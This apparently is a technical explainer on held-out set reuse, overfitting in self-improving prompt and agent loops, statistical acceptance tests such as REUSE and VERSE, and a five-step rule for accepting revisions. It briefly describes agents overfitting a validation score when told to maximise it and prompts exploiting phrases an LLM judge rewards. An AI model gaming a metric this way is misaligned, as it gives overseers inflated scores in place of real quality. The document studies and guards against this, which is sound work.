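People can also prefer a version for a bad reason. In the essay experiment, invented anecdotes may have raised the human scores. Evaluators therefore need to see the source material and answer a separate question about accuracy. Comparing versions of similar length would show whether people prefer one only because it is longer.

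### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set provides independent evidence only while it has no influence on the outputs. Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts that each have a true pass rate of 70%, and tests each on 200 held-out tasks. The standard error of each result is about 3.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 results will be about 6 points too high on average, by luck. A developer who picks that prompt and reports its score has used the held-out set as a proxy metric.

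Further rounds make this worse because the next prompt builds on one that happened to suit those 200 tasks. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposed a partial solution, letting analysts query the held-out data only through an algorithm that limits what the answers reveal.

*VERSE* (2026) applies this idea to an optimiser that improves the software around an AI agent. The paper bounds how much information each kind of feedback can reveal per round. With 100 validation tasks, "improved or not" reveals at most 1 bit, the number of failures reveals at most 6.7 bits, and a list of the tasks whose outcomes changed reveals at most 158 bits. VERSE also reruns a task when its outcome changes, and counts the change only if it happens again.

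Limiting feedback to one bit per attempt may do little harm to performance. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude agents developed machine-learning models on eight datasets. Agents told only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as those that saw full scores. Ordinary reuse of the validation data also caused little overfitting, probably because good solutions were simple. One recipe for training a language model still worked after compression to 16 tokens (words or parts of words). But when agents could access the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score above all else, that score was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

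Those validation sets were large, mostly 5,000 to 50,000 examples. With 5,000 examples and up to 50 attempts, the paper's guaranteed margin of error grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With 100 examples, the same formula gives 17 and 33 points. Developers who tune prompts on a few dozen cases therefore have a much weaker guarantee.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a stricter test for accepting new versions. REUSE compares the old and new versions on the same tasks and ignores tasks where both pass or both fail. It then calculates how likely the new version's wins would be if a coin toss decided each remaining task. The optimiser receives only REUSE's decision to accept or reject the change.

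REUSE spreads its total allowed error, such as 5%, over every sequence of decisions that could have led to the current comparison. With one candidate per round, the first comparison gets an error limit of 1.25%, so seven wins and no losses would be enough. In round ten, after two accepted changes, the limit is about one in a million, and the new version would need 20 wins without a loss. (REUSE actually reserves part of each limit for estimating total progress, which makes the requirements slightly stricter.)

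In a 200-round experiment, a model revised a program for classifying types of forest cover. All the changes REUSE accepted were real improvements, while up to 20.7% of those accepted under other rules were not. REUSE's final programs were within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. The evaluation sets had thousands of examples, though, and with a small set REUSE would reject many real but modest improvements.

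Two other papers address the same problem. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) derives how large a reused validation set has to be. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) avoids reuse by finalizing each candidate and then collecting a fresh sample to test it.

All of these methods guard against lucky scores on particular examples, but not against a flawed metric. If a prompt wins by using a phrase that an LLM judge rewards, REUSE will correctly certify that its score improved, even if the output is no better.

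### A rule for accepting revisions

People can't judge every revision of every answer, but they can audit a sample and use the results to set a rule that the refinement loop applies automatically. The following rule combines safeguards that researchers have mostly studied separately, so a developer would still need to test them together.

1. **Set the limits first.** Fix the maximum number of rounds and the smallest gain in score that counts. One or two rounds is a reasonable start, since most gains come early. Scoring the same text several times shows how much the score varies by chance, and a smaller gain than that should not count.
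2. **Record every round.** Save the full text, the feedback, all the scores, the length, and the versions of the generator and evaluator. Include at least one metric of a different kind that has no part in feedback or selection.
3. **Check requirements separately.** Reject a revision that contradicts the source or breaks something that worked before, however high its score.
4. **Stop** at the round limit, when the gain is too small, or when the separate metric falls sharply as the main score rises. Stop as well if the feedback contradicts the task, as the wrong tests in COBALT did, and report the conflict to a person.
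5. **Compare the last accepted version with the first draft.** Use an evaluator in a fresh context, without labels, and run the comparison in both orders because a judge may favour whichever text comes first. Return the first draft unless the revision wins both times.

Developers can add a threshold like ProMiSe's to step 4 if people have checked what quality it corresponds to. The evaluator in step 5 is also a proxy, but the loop does little to optimize for its preferences, because it chooses only once between two texts and gives the generator no feedback. Developers would optimize for those preferences more if they kept adjusting the loop until the evaluator preferred more of its revisions.

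If a prompt will be reused, someone who knows the task should also read the changes, delete any exploit, and keep the old prompt available. The final test should cover the whole system. Wahi notes that a new prompt can make an exploit more common and best-of-n can then select it, even if each component seemed safe on its own.

Developers can use the audit to decide whether to run the loop at all. Suppose refinement changes 300 of 1,000 summaries, and people compare 200 of the changed ones with their first drafts. If the refined version wins 108 times, or 54%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 61%, which includes 50%, so the developer should keep returning first drafts for this task. Adding comparisons until the result becomes significant would bias the test, so a larger audit needs a new sample and a size fixed in advance. If the refined version wins 116 times, or 58%, the interval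 runs from 51% to 65%, which is reasonable evidence that people prefer the refined summaries. But the first drafts are still the better choice if refinement introduced more factual errors than it corrected in the same audit.
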